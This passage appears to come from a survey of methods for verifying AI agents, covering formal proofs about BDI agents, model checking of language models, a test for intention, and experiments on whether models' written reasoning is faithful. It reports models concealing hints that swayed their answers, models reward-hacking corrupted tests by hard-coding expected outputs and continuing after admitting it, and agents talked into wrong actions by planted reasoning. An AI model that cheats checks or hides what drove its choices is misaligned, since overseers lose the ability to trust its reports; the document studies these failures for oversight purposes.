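An assistant that never contacts anyone would pass both versions of the disclosure rule, so the reviewer also needs a rule that requires action. Dennis and colleagues checked such a rule for a robot that lifts rubble after an earthquake. Under this rule, if the robot believes it knows where a trapped person is, it must eventually either intend to free the person or believe the person is free.

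### A satellite that changes its own fuel lines

Dennis and colleagues also verified an agent that controls a satellite in low Earth orbit and has to move it to its place in a formation. The satellite has thrusters along three axes, each with two fuel lines, and the agent can switch to the second line if the first one breaks.

They first listed every input that could reach the decision-making program, such as "thruster *x* is broken". During the search, AJPF supplied these inputs in all combinations, including ones that would be unlikely in orbit. Where a result depended on the rest of the satellite working, they wrote that assumption into the rule.

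| What they proved | States searched | Time |
|---|---|---|
| With no thruster failures, and if planning and manoeuvres succeed, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| If any thruster may fail but planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| If only thruster *x* may fail, and planning, manoeuvres and repairs succeed, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
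| The agent tells the lead agent that it is holding its position only if it believes that it is | 472 | 3 min 15 s |

The developers had already tested the software in simulation and on a physical test rig. Verification still uncovered cases that the agent could not handle, such as a thruster that broke again after the agent had repaired it. The developers added plans for these cases.

The last result in the table proves that the agent can never claim to hold a position that it doesn't believe it holds, so this kind of message is faithful to the agent's beliefs. The proof is possible because the program stores the belief separately from the message, which lets AJPF compare the two.

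The times come from an ordinary laptop of the period. A modern computer would be faster, but the main obstacle would still be the number of combinations. Ten independent yes-or-no inputs can occur in 1,024 combinations, and twenty in more than a million. Dennis and colleagues could not check the third result with failures in all three thrusters because the search became too large.

### What the proof leaves out

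These proofs cover the agent's decisions given its beliefs, which may be false. In another example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a buried person. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot finds the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays still. The proof fails without the last assumption, because the person could keep moving to squares the robot has already left.

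The therapy assistant depends even more on its inputs. A trained network would probably read the patient's messages and decide whether to add the belief that there is a risk. If the network added this belief whenever someone mentioned a park, the assistant would disclose the locations of people going for a walk while still obeying the rule. Dennis and colleagues intend their method to be combined with separate analyses of the other components. For the cruise control, other researchers had already proved that a formula for the safe distance prevents collisions. Nobody has such a formula for the risk of suicide, so the developers would have to measure how often the network is wrong.

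Dennis and colleagues also state that they did not consider malicious agents sending false messages. A satellite operator may be able to accept this limitation, but some people will lie to an assistant that talks to the public.

The disclosure rule also does not establish why the assistant discloses. Suppose one of its plans is triggered when the patient's employer asks for the patient's location, and the plan's guard requires the assistant to believe there is a risk. The assistant would then never disclose without believing there is a risk, as the rule requires, but it would be acting on the employer's request. A reviewer can find this by reading the plan's trigger. A reviewer therefore needs both the proof that the assistant follows the rule and a readable program that shows what prompts it to disclose.

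Similar limits apply to proofs about ethics. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes an earlier proof that the agent controlling an autonomous vehicle never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan, in which case it picks the least unethical one. Whether the agent "knows" a plan is unethical depends on the ethical principles people gave it and on its beliefs about the situation.

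Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that proofs before deployment are not enough for agents that later learn new rules or revise their objectives, and proposes that such agents also check themselves while they run. The designer chooses conditions that should hold over some period and can attach a countermeasure to each, such as replacing a faulty component. These checks can catch unforeseen violations, but only of conditions the designer specified.

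Despite these limits, *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends leaving an autonomous system's high-level decisions to symbolic components such as BDI agents, so that people can verify them. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) repeats the advice and adds that developers could translate the verified rules into ordinary language, so people without formal training can check whether the rules match what they wanted.

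### Agents that run on language models

A language model has no list of beliefs for AJPF to inspect, but a model checker can still analyse its actions. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool for this. The tool describes a situation in a prompt, reads the language model's chosen action from the reply and works out which situations could follow. It repeats this until it has covered every situation the language model's choices can lead to. A model checker then calculates the exact probability of a bad outcome.

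The experiments tested five small models, with up to about seven billion parameters, on three simple tasks. In one, the model drives a taxi and must not run out of fuel. Three of the five models were certain to run out. In another, the model crosses a slippery frozen lake and must not fall through a hole. Four models fell in with a probability of at least 0.96, compared with 0.18 for a small network trained on the task.

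The fifth model never fell in, but its choices could lead to only four of the sixteen squares. The goal was six moves away, so the model could never reach it. A reviewer who checked only for falls would have approved this model, which has the same problem as the assistant that never contacts anyone.

The method checks a model's actions, not its reasons, so it would give the same result for two models that chose the same actions for different reasons. It also requires the model to choose based only on the current situation and to give the same answer every time, which Gross and colleagues ensured by fixing the random seed. Checking one model that writes out its reasoning took over four hours on the frozen lake, which has only 17 possible states. The models tested are far weaker than current ones, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how a good model would behave. Checking a better model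 would still take time, because the method has to query it in every reachable situation.

Others check an agent's plan, or each action just before the agent takes it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety for agents based on language models. It identifies translating requirements into formal rules as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. If a lender has a language model translate its rule about applicants' sex, the checker may correctly prove something the lender never asked for.

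In one study in the review, blocking individual actions stopped 94% of the unsafe ones, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Only that study supports the finding, and Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main claims their lowest certainty rating.

In the review, a safety rule concerns the sequence of an agent's actions and states. A rule such as "never send a location without first looking up the emergency contact" fits this form. A rule about the agent's beliefs fits only if the developers store those beliefs where a checker can read them. They could do this by using the language model only to turn messages into beliefs and to word replies, and leaving decisions to a small belief-desire-intention (BDI) program. They could then prove that the program follows the disclosure rule, but would still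 have to test whether the beliefs the language model supplies are true.

### Doing one thing in order to get another

When a trained network makes the decision itself, a reviewer needs a definition of intention that does not depend on reading stored goals. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would remove its reason to act. For example, Alice would no longer want to water her plants if they were guaranteed to grow anyway, so she waters them in order to make them grow.

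They represent a decision as a causal model, which links the agent's choice to its consequences, and those consequences to a utility (a number for how good the result is for the agent). Suppose the agent follows policy π. It intends the outcomes *Y* if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

E[*U*; π] ≤ E[*U*; π′, with *Y* fixed as under π]

E[*U*; π] is the utility the agent expects from what it did. The right-hand side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if *Y* were guaranteed to turn out the same way as under π. If the alternative would then be at least as good, securing *Y* was the agent's reason for preferring π. The inequality must also fail if any outcome is removed from *Y*, so that *Y* contains nothing unnecessary. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which *Y* is fixed, because an agent may intend an outcome only in some of them.

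The definition gives a test for the earlier agent that chose between two ways of preparing a report. Option A used data on file and was worth 8. Option B sent the client's records to an outside service and was worth 12 before a deduction of 5. The agent chose A and could have explained, "I used the data on file in order to protect your privacy." To test this, we guarantee the client's privacy under option B as well, for instance by having her consent to sharing the records:

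| | Agent that deducts 5 for a breach | Agent that deducts 5 for the service's fee |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of A | 8 | 8 |
| Utility of B | 7 | 7 |
| Utility of B with privacy guaranteed | 12 | 7 |
| Did it choose A in order to protect privacy? | Yes, since 8 ≤ 12 | No, since 8 > 7 |

The guarantee separates the two agents because it removes one possible reason and leaves the other in place.

The definition also distinguishes intended results from side effects. When B was worth 14, the agent that deducts 5 for a breach sent the records out, for a utility of 9. If the better report were guaranteed, A would be worth 14, which is more than 9, so the agent intended the better report. If the breach were guaranteed, A would be worth 3, which is less than 9, so the agent did not intend the breach. The agent could truthfully tell the client that it didn't intend to breach her privacy when it sent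 her records out, although it knew that sending them would do so. She may care more about what the agent was willing to accept, which the definition excludes by design.

Agents often have several reasons for an action. In Ward and colleagues' example, Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, and none of these benefits would be enough by itself to make her donate. Guaranteeing only the tax reduction might not change her decision, since the other two benefits together might still be enough. A tester who tried one reason at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that she had none, so the definition allows *Y* to contain several outcomes. The charity also signs her up for a newsletter, but that is not among her reasons, because guaranteeing the other three outcomes would change her decision without guaranteeing the newsletter as well.

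### Tests on a game and on GPT-4

The formula requires the agent's utility and its beliefs about cause and effect, which a tester rarely knows for a trained network. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version that uses only behaviour. The tester fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller set of fixed outcomes would have the same effect, the agent intended the outcome.

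Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. Researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level. By the behavioural definition, this agent did not go to the end in order to get the coin, even though it was rewarded in training for getting it. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course when the coin moved, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin. They note that a full test would also have to try every combination of outcomes that includes getting the coin, which is not feasible.

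Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, now several generations old, by adding sentences to its prompts. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to make him seek help.

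In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, but stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana. If the user had mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. This control shows that GPT-4 was not just reacting to the mention of any fruit.

Applied mechanically, the definition gave a misleading result in a third case. GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. The definition therefore implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach him. Or it may have recognised them from the start,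 and the added sentence changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness.

In both explanations, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. A tester could check for this with a sentence that names C-4 without implying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 also refuses in that case, its refusal is no evidence about what the translation was meant to achieve. The heart-attack case needs a similar control, such as a sentence mentioning an ambulance on its way to someone else. Ward and colleagues present these conversations as demonstrations and do not measure how often GPT-4 changes its answer when a tester adds something irrelevant.

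### Whether goals depend on the observer

A programmer entered the therapy assistant's goals, and anyone can look them up. Some philosophers doubt that there is any fact about what a trained network's goals are. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is directed at a goal. In their view, such a measurement shows only how well the system fits the model an observer has chosen for it.

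They mainly criticise a measure, proposed by MacDermott and other researchers in 2024, of how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is pursuing some goal. One objection is that an observer can always divide the possible goals more finely. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want this piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. Another objection is that these models usually describe one agent in a fixed environment. When two mice respond to each other, the calculations quickly become too large to carry out.

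They also question whether a tester could find goals by looking inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the program did no better than chance. The result shows that networks can reach the same goal with very different weights. It is weak evidence about methods that examine a network's activity while it works, since the program saw only the weights.

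The objection about fine description also applies to Ward and colleagues' definition. An agent might use the data on file to protect the client's privacy or to avoid a complaint from her. Her consent guarantees both outcomes, so it can't show which one mattered. A tester could separate the two goals with a breach she would never discover, but someone could then propose a third description. There is no reason to think this process ends with one correct list of the agent's goals.

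An auditor does not need such a list. The explanation "The agent chose A in order to protect privacy, and not to save the fee" implies that the agent will switch to B if the client consents, and whether this is true does not depend on who makes the prediction. The auditor chooses which explanations to compare, but the agent's behavior determines the result. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goals can be useful in suitable settings, as long as people state the assumptions behind them.

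*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses the term "interpretationist" for the view, held by some philosophers, that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The paper takes no position on this view, but points out that researchers have had no systematic way to test whether attributing beliefs to a language model helps predict what it will do in new situations. If it does not help, an auditor cannot rely on explanations that cite the model's beliefs.

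For someone applying Ward and colleagues' test, its assumptions matter more than the philosophical dispute. The researchers prove that the behavioural version agrees with the original definition if the agent makes the best choice under every change to its situation and departs from the alternative policy only for a strictly higher utility. The tester and the agent must also agree on what causes what. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to meeting these conditions for the test to be useful, but admit that it is unclear how far language models meet them.

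A flawed agent can mislead the tester in either direction. If it overlooks the line of the prompt that gives the client's consent, it will stay with option A, and the tester will reject a true claim about privacy. If it switches options whenever the wording changes, the tester may accept a false one. The test also doesn't require the agent to have anything like a mind. A thermostat turns off the heating when the sun warms the room, so by the behavioural definition it was heating the room in order to make it warm.

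## Testing whether written reasoning drives a language model's actions

A tester can edit everything a language model reads, including the model's own earlier reasoning. Suppose the credit agent's stated reason for choosing a field is that marital status predicts repayment. The tester can change the prompt, cut sentences from the reasoning or alter the data, and see whether the agent's design changes as that reason implies. Most of these methods go back to 2023. That year, Turpin and colleagues biased models' prompts in ways that the models' explanations never mentioned, and Lanham and colleagues shortened and corrupted models' reasoning to see whether their answers changed.

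### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably made the difference, so a faithful rationale would mention it. A lender could test the credit agent by adding a note to its prompt that the head of lending likes the personal-status field. If the agent includes the field only when the note is there, but its rationale mentions only stable households, the rationale omits what changed the design.

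Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered every question without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer or a leaked answer key. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. In these cases, the rate at which a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

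How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the type of hint. They acknowledged the professor's opinion in 53.9% of cases, but their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, found that eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. This is much lower than Young's figure, but the two aren't comparable because Mehta also counted trials in which the model ignored the hint. Omitting a hint the model didn't use doesn't make a rationale unfaithful, so 20.7% is not a faithfulness rate.

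Mehta also tested whether instructions could make models report hints more often. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning barely raised the rate, to 21.8%. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised it to 100%, but the models also seemed to report a hint in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. The automatic count relies on words such as "hint" and "notice", so some of these may be replies saying that there was no hint. This second instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made models 23.7 points more likely to follow a misleading hint, so a lender who adds one like it may get worse credit models along with more disclosures.

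### What silence about a hint shows

When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta takes this to suggest that they saw the hints and chose not to report them. But the follow-up doesn't establish what a model was using when it first answered, because the hint was still in the conversation and the model could have found it by rereading the question when asked.

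Leaving a hint out of the written reasoning is evidence of unfaithfulness only if the hint changed the answer, and a single switch to the hinted answer doesn't prove that it did. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. Even if a hint has no effect, the model will switch from the other answer to the hinted one in a quarter of all pairs of runs. A tester has to repeat the question or reduce the randomness, as Young did by setting the models to give their most likely output.

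Proving that a rationale omits a hint's influence doesn't show how much of the rationale is wrong. The model may have ruled out two of the four answers as it says, then let the hint decide between the rest, in which case its account of ruling out the two answers would be accurate. A model can also mention a hint without admitting its influence. If it writes "the professor suggests B, but I will work it out myself" and then picks B, it may still have followed the professor.

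### Thinking text and final answers

A reasoning model's chain of thought, or thinking text, is separate from the answer that users see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two in 10,506 cases where the same 12 models gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. A program searched each text for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked":

| Where the hint's keywords appear | Cases | Share |
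|---|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

An auditor would find a mention of the hint in about 33% of these cases by reading only the answers, and in 88% by reading the thinking text. The gap is much larger for some models. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest faithfulness rate in *Lie to Me*, but in 92.5% of cases here it mentioned the hint only in its thinking text. Before relying on a model's faithfulness rate, a lender should find out which text the researchers read and whether its own auditors will have access to it.

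*Lie to Me* suggests that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that longer texts have room for more considerations. The keywords are also crude, since words such as "pattern" and "source" can appear for other reasons. The study also counted every answer that matched the hint's wrong suggestion, which may include some that a model would have given without the hint.

### Removing reasoning steps

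Hint tests look for influences that the reasoning leaves out. To find out whether the model uses what the reasoning contains, researchers edit the reasoning itself. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They call the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer "necessity". They also gave each sentence alone and checked whether the model still reached the same answer, which they call "sufficiency". Their combined score is

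score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

It is high when most sentences matter and no single one is enough. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks, mostly with several hundred examples per task. The table shows necessity for seven of the models on two tasks, judging whether a film review is positive and solving school mathematics problems:

| Model | Film reviews | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |
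| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 28.4% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |

OpenAI's o4-mini needed 74–88% of its reasoning steps on five of the six tasks and 24% on medical questions. Most general-purpose models needed fewer than 18% of their steps on the two tasks in the table.

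Basu and Chakraborty attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The evidence for this is weak, partly because xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode. They classified Grok-4 as lacking such training because of how it behaved, so its behaviour can't support their explanation.

Low necessity also has more than one possible explanation. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems without written reasoning and 96% with it, yet removing any one sentence almost never changed its answer. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the structure of the reasoning helps while its specific steps are arbitrary. But the steps may contain overlapping information. If one sentence contains 12 × 4 = 48 and the next contains 48 + 5 = 53, a model that loses the first can still read 48 in the second. Ward and colleagues' example of Alice's donation to charity raises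 the same problem.

A tester can handle overlap by corrupting a step instead of deleting it. If she changes 48 to 47 wherever it appears and the model answers 52, the model used the altered number. If it still answers 53, it either recalculated or ignored the text.

Some tasks also need little reasoning, such as classifying a review that calls a film "very, very slow." When Basu and Chakraborty wrote reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, necessity for Claude Opus was 35%, compared with 3% for reviews with a single cue. A lender should therefore run the test on its own task. Asking the model for better reasoning does not replace the test. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote more steps, but necessity was 15.4%, compared with 14.1% with the ordinary prompt.

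### Four hundred household choices

The experiments described so far tested answers to questions. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent's choice of action in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cleaning a spoon and putting it on the dining table.

For each step in a record of an expert agent's actions, they had an untrained copy of the model Qwen3-8B propose an action and kept the proposal if it differed from the expert's. They then showed the model both actions in random order and asked it to think about which was better. They rewarded the model for its answer and not its reasoning, giving 1 for choosing the expert's action and 0.1 for choosing a different but permissible one, with a penalty of 0.5 for an answer in the wrong format.

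The researchers then gave the original and trained models 400 new pairs of actions. In one condition, each model wrote its own reasoning and then chose an action. In another, they closed the reasoning section before the model could write anything in it. In the third, they filled the section with a plausible argument for the wrong action, presented as the model's own, and let the model write only its choice.

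| Result on 400 choices | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with its own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Correct with no reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Correct after the wrong argument | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Chose the action the wrong argument favoured | 81.75% | 28.25% |

The trained model made 346 correct choices with reasoning and 323 without it. Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that its reasoning is relevant to what it does, but the effect is small, since the model kept 93% of its accuracy without reasoning. Part of the drop could also come from the unfamiliar format. The result doesn't establish that the specific reasons the model writes improve its choices, because writing anything relevant before choosing might also help.

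The original model chose no better with its own reasoning than without it, so that reasoning seems to have done nothing useful. Yet the model followed the planted argument in 327 of 400 cases, so the text in its reasoning section strongly influenced its choice.

### Resisting a bad rationale and relying on one's own

The trained model's 50.75% is a success for many purposes, since an agent that someone can talk into the wrong action is dangerous. But it is ambiguous evidence of faithfulness. A model may reject a wrong argument because it processes the argument and detects the flaw, or because its action is already fixed and the text has no effect. In the second case, the model's own written reasoning would have no effect on its action either.

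To separate the two, a tester could also plant a sound argument for a correct action that the model would not have chosen by itself:

| How the model treats its reasoning text | After a wrong argument | After a sound argument |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys whatever it says | Chooses the wrong action | Switches to the right action |
| Ignores it | Keeps its own choice | Keeps its own choice |
| Assesses it and acts on the result | Rejects the argument | Switches to the right action |

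Liu and colleagues' three conditions do not include the sound argument, so they can't fully distinguish the second kind of model from the third. The 5.75-point drop without reasoning suggests that the trained model relies at least partly on its text.

A developer who confuses a model's resistance to planted arguments with its tendency to follow its own reasoning could train for the wrong one. Rewarding resistance could teach the model to disregard its reasoning, and rewarding it for following its reasoning could make it easier to mislead. Basu and Chakraborty found that the models that scored highest on their test were also more likely to give in to a user's mistaken opinion, which is a sign of this tension.

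### Changing the factor the model calls decisive

The third procedure starts from the content of the rationale. The tester finds the factor that the model called decisive, changes it and checks whether the model then behaves as its account implies. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this test as a function φ. Let *p* be the prompt, *c* the chain of thought and *a* the answer. The tester constructs a second prompt *p*′ by changing what *c* called decisive and gets a second answer *a*′. Then

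φ = 0 if *c* explains the difference between the two cases, and φ = −1 if it does not

The credit agent's stated reason for choosing the personal-status field was that marital status indicates a stable household. The lender can split that field into two, one for marital status and one for sex, and run the agent again. If the stated reason is true, the agent should choose only the field for marital status. If it chooses only the field for sex, the stated reason is false. If it chooses both, marital status may have mattered, but the stated reason was incomplete.

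Unlike a hint test, this test can expose a false reason without the tester having to guess the true one. But it works only if the rationale is specific enough to check, which "I weighed all the relevant factors" is not. The altered prompt must also change only the factor in question, which was hard to do in the example of GPT-4 and the explosives recipe. Lee and colleagues' Rationale Consistency Score applies a related test to the finished credit model.

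### Why the measures disagree

The procedures give very different pictures of current models, partly because they count different things:

| Study | What the percentage counts | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Young, *Lie to Me* | Answers influenced by a hint whose reasoning acknowledges it | 39.7–89.9% |
| Mehta | All answers to hinted questions that mention the hint | 2.0–57.1% |
| Young, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* | Wrong, hinted answers where only the thinking text mentions the hint | 19.6–94.7% |
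| Basu and Chakraborty | Sentences whose removal changes the verdict on a film review | 0.0–88.3% |

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, explain a deeper source of disagreement. They ask whether the information that determines the answer passes through the written reasoning. With *P* for the prompt, *C* for the chain of thought and *A* for the answer, they set three requirements:

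- Sufficiency: someone who reads only the reasoning can predict the answer. The remaining uncertainty, *H*(*A* | *C*), is low.
- Completeness: once we know the reasoning, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

A chain of thought can be necessary for an agent's action but incomplete as an explanation of it. Suppose the credit agent needs a calculation in its reasoning to produce its design, but chose that calculation because of a note from the head of lending. Deleting the calculation changes the design, so the reasoning is necessary, but it is incomplete because it omits the note.

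Hint tests therefore mainly check whether the written reasoning is complete, while step deletion checks whether its steps are necessary for the answer. The same model family can do well on one and badly on the other. Removing a step from the mathematical reasoning of two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 changed the answer more than 90% of the time, but in an earlier hint study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged only 39% of the hints it used. By contrast, GPT-OSS-120B's thinking text nearly always mentioned the hint, but its answers depended on only 11% of its steps in mathematics.

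Researchers can also disagree about a single property. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A hint giving a professor's opinion was among the least acknowledged when a language model judged the reasoning, but the most acknowledged when a program searched for keywords.

Jia and colleagues compared their measures with a hint test on two models. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen3-8B also ranked higher on most of their measures, but it ranked lower on one that records how far a model's answer shifts when its reasoning is hidden from it. Jia and colleagues treat this as a fault in the measure, but they also describe necessity and completeness as independent, so Qwen3-8B could acknowledge hints more often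 and still depend less on its reasoning.

### Informative without being faithful

In *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, Šekrst (2026) concludes from this literature that a strong model can often solve a problem internally and then write a plausible explanation, and that training teaches it which explanations people accept. That may describe some of the models in the step-deletion study, but it fits o4-mini poorly, since removing most of its steps changed its answer.

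Baker and colleagues, whose argument Young summarises, reply that reasoning can be useful to a monitor even when it is unfaithful. With the credit agent, a reviewer could use the rationales to detect a pattern of discrimination, but not to clear an individual design. Suppose the agent mentions applicants' sex in 40% of the rationales for designs where that information made the difference. A reviewer who reads ten such rationales has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one admission, so she will probably discover the practice. But if she has a single design to approve, and one design in ten relies on sex, a rationale that doesn't mention sex lowers the chance that the design relies on it only from 10% to about 6%.

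The calculation assumes that the agent omits the consideration at random. If the agent always omits it, ten rationales that don't mention it are no more reassuring than one. Young cites a finding of this kind, in which models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### Training models to reason faithfully

Developers who try to improve faithfulness by scoring the rationale run into the reward design problems described earlier. Jia and colleagues keep the reward unchanged and change how the model learns from it. In CoT Gradient, their most consistent method, only the reasoning text directly contributes to updates of the model's weights. This gives the model less opportunity to learn shortcuts straight from the prompt to the answer.

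They first trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to copy the guess and rarely mentioned it. All four of their methods made it mention the guess much more often. The researchers then changed the guess in either the prompt or the reasoning to see which change affected the answer more. After ordinary training, changing the prompt had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient and two of the other methods, changing the reasoning had at least as large an effect as changing the prompt, so the guess mentioned in the reasoning did influence the answer.

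The results on cheating are less encouraging. Another model had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded for passing a visible set of tests. It learned to write a table of the expected answers instead of fixing the program. Three of the four methods, including CoT Gradient, made the model describe this trick in its reasoning, but it kept cheating.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained a model on mathematics without hints and then planted wrong ones. CoT Gradient neither reduced accuracy on ordinary problems nor stopped the model from following wrong hints. It did keep the hints visible in the reasoning in about 90% of cases, by the looser of two measures, while ordinary training made them less visible over time. The looser measure may overstate how often this happened, because a model about to give the hinted number as its answer is likely to write that number down. All of these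 models are small, with one to twelve billion parameters.

Pres and colleagues propose to train on the altered-factor test directly, by adding it to the usual objective:

maximise *L* + λ · E[φ]

Here *L* is the ordinary training objective, E[φ] is the average result of the test and λ is the test's weight. This has the same form as Lee and colleagues' reward for the credit agent. They argue for the approach but do not measure how well it works for chains of thought. They warn that a model might satisfy such a test with empty or overcautious answers, and they cite work in which training for consistency made models defer more to users. A model can also become consistent by changing its behaviour to match its explanation. The lender would welcome this if the credit agent says that it ignores applicants' sex, but if the agent gives a bad reason, training could make it act on that reason.

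Basu and Chakraborty reward a model for depending on the individual steps of its written reasoning. Their method scored −0.13 on this reward, which is better than the −0.34 of earlier methods but still negative. The reward is a doubtful target, because a model could earn it by failing whenever a step is missing, which would make the model more fragile without making its explanations more honest.

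### Citing a principle and obeying it

A lender might give the credit agent a written rule against using applicants' sex and be reassured when the agent's reasoning cites the rule. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether that reassurance is justified. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, so that the model could pass only by cheating, for instance by writing the expected answers into its code. It cheated on 27% of the tasks, but the rate fell to 2% when the prompt included a list of principles against cheating.

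Another language model labelled the sentences in the reasoning that cited these principles. Meek and colleagues used the labels to find a pattern of internal activity associated with citing them. The model's activity matched this pattern more closely during reasoning that explicitly refused to cheat than during reasoning that led to cheating. Strengthening the pattern whenever it was weak tended to work less well than limiting the pattern associated with cheating, which cut the cheating rate to 3% or lower.

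So the principles changed behaviour, and citing them looks similar, inside the model, to refusing to cheat. Neither result shows whether runs that cite a principle obey it more often than runs that don't. Even if they obeyed it much more often, the citation might not be the cause, because the prompt could produce the citation and the obedience separately. A tester could check for a causal link by deleting the citation from the reasoning, leaving the principle in the prompt, and seeing whether the model starts to cheat.

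In 3,239 cases from Young's keyword study, the model gave the answer suggested by a hint that the prompt presented as improperly obtained. In most of them, the thinking text contained a word such as "unauthorized" or "leaked". The model may only have been repeating the prompt's wording. Young also selected these cases because the model had followed the hint, so they can't be used to estimate how often a model writes such a word and then doesn't follow the hint. But they show that a model can write down the consideration against an action and then take the action anyway.

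## Testing single claims and auditing the test

Lee and colleagues include the result of their retraining test, which they call the Rationale Consistency Score, in the credit agent's reward. It is the *s* in *R* = *Q* + λ · *s*. An agent rewarded for its test result has an incentive to game the test, so most of their paper is about whether the score stays reliable when it is part of the reward.

### Contradicting one claim at a time

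Their software splits the rationale into claims and builds a version of the design that contradicts each one. If the agent claims that a field is important, the software removes the field. If it claims that a type of model suits the data, the software substitutes another type, and if it defends a setting, the software changes the setting. The software then retrains the altered design and measures its accuracy. The score is the average loss:

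*s* = (1/*n*) · Σ max(0, *Q* − *Q*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of claims, *Q* is the accuracy of the original design and *Q*ᵢ is the accuracy of the version that contradicts claim *i*. If the altered version is more accurate than the original, the loss counts as zero.

Suppose the credit agent makes four claims:

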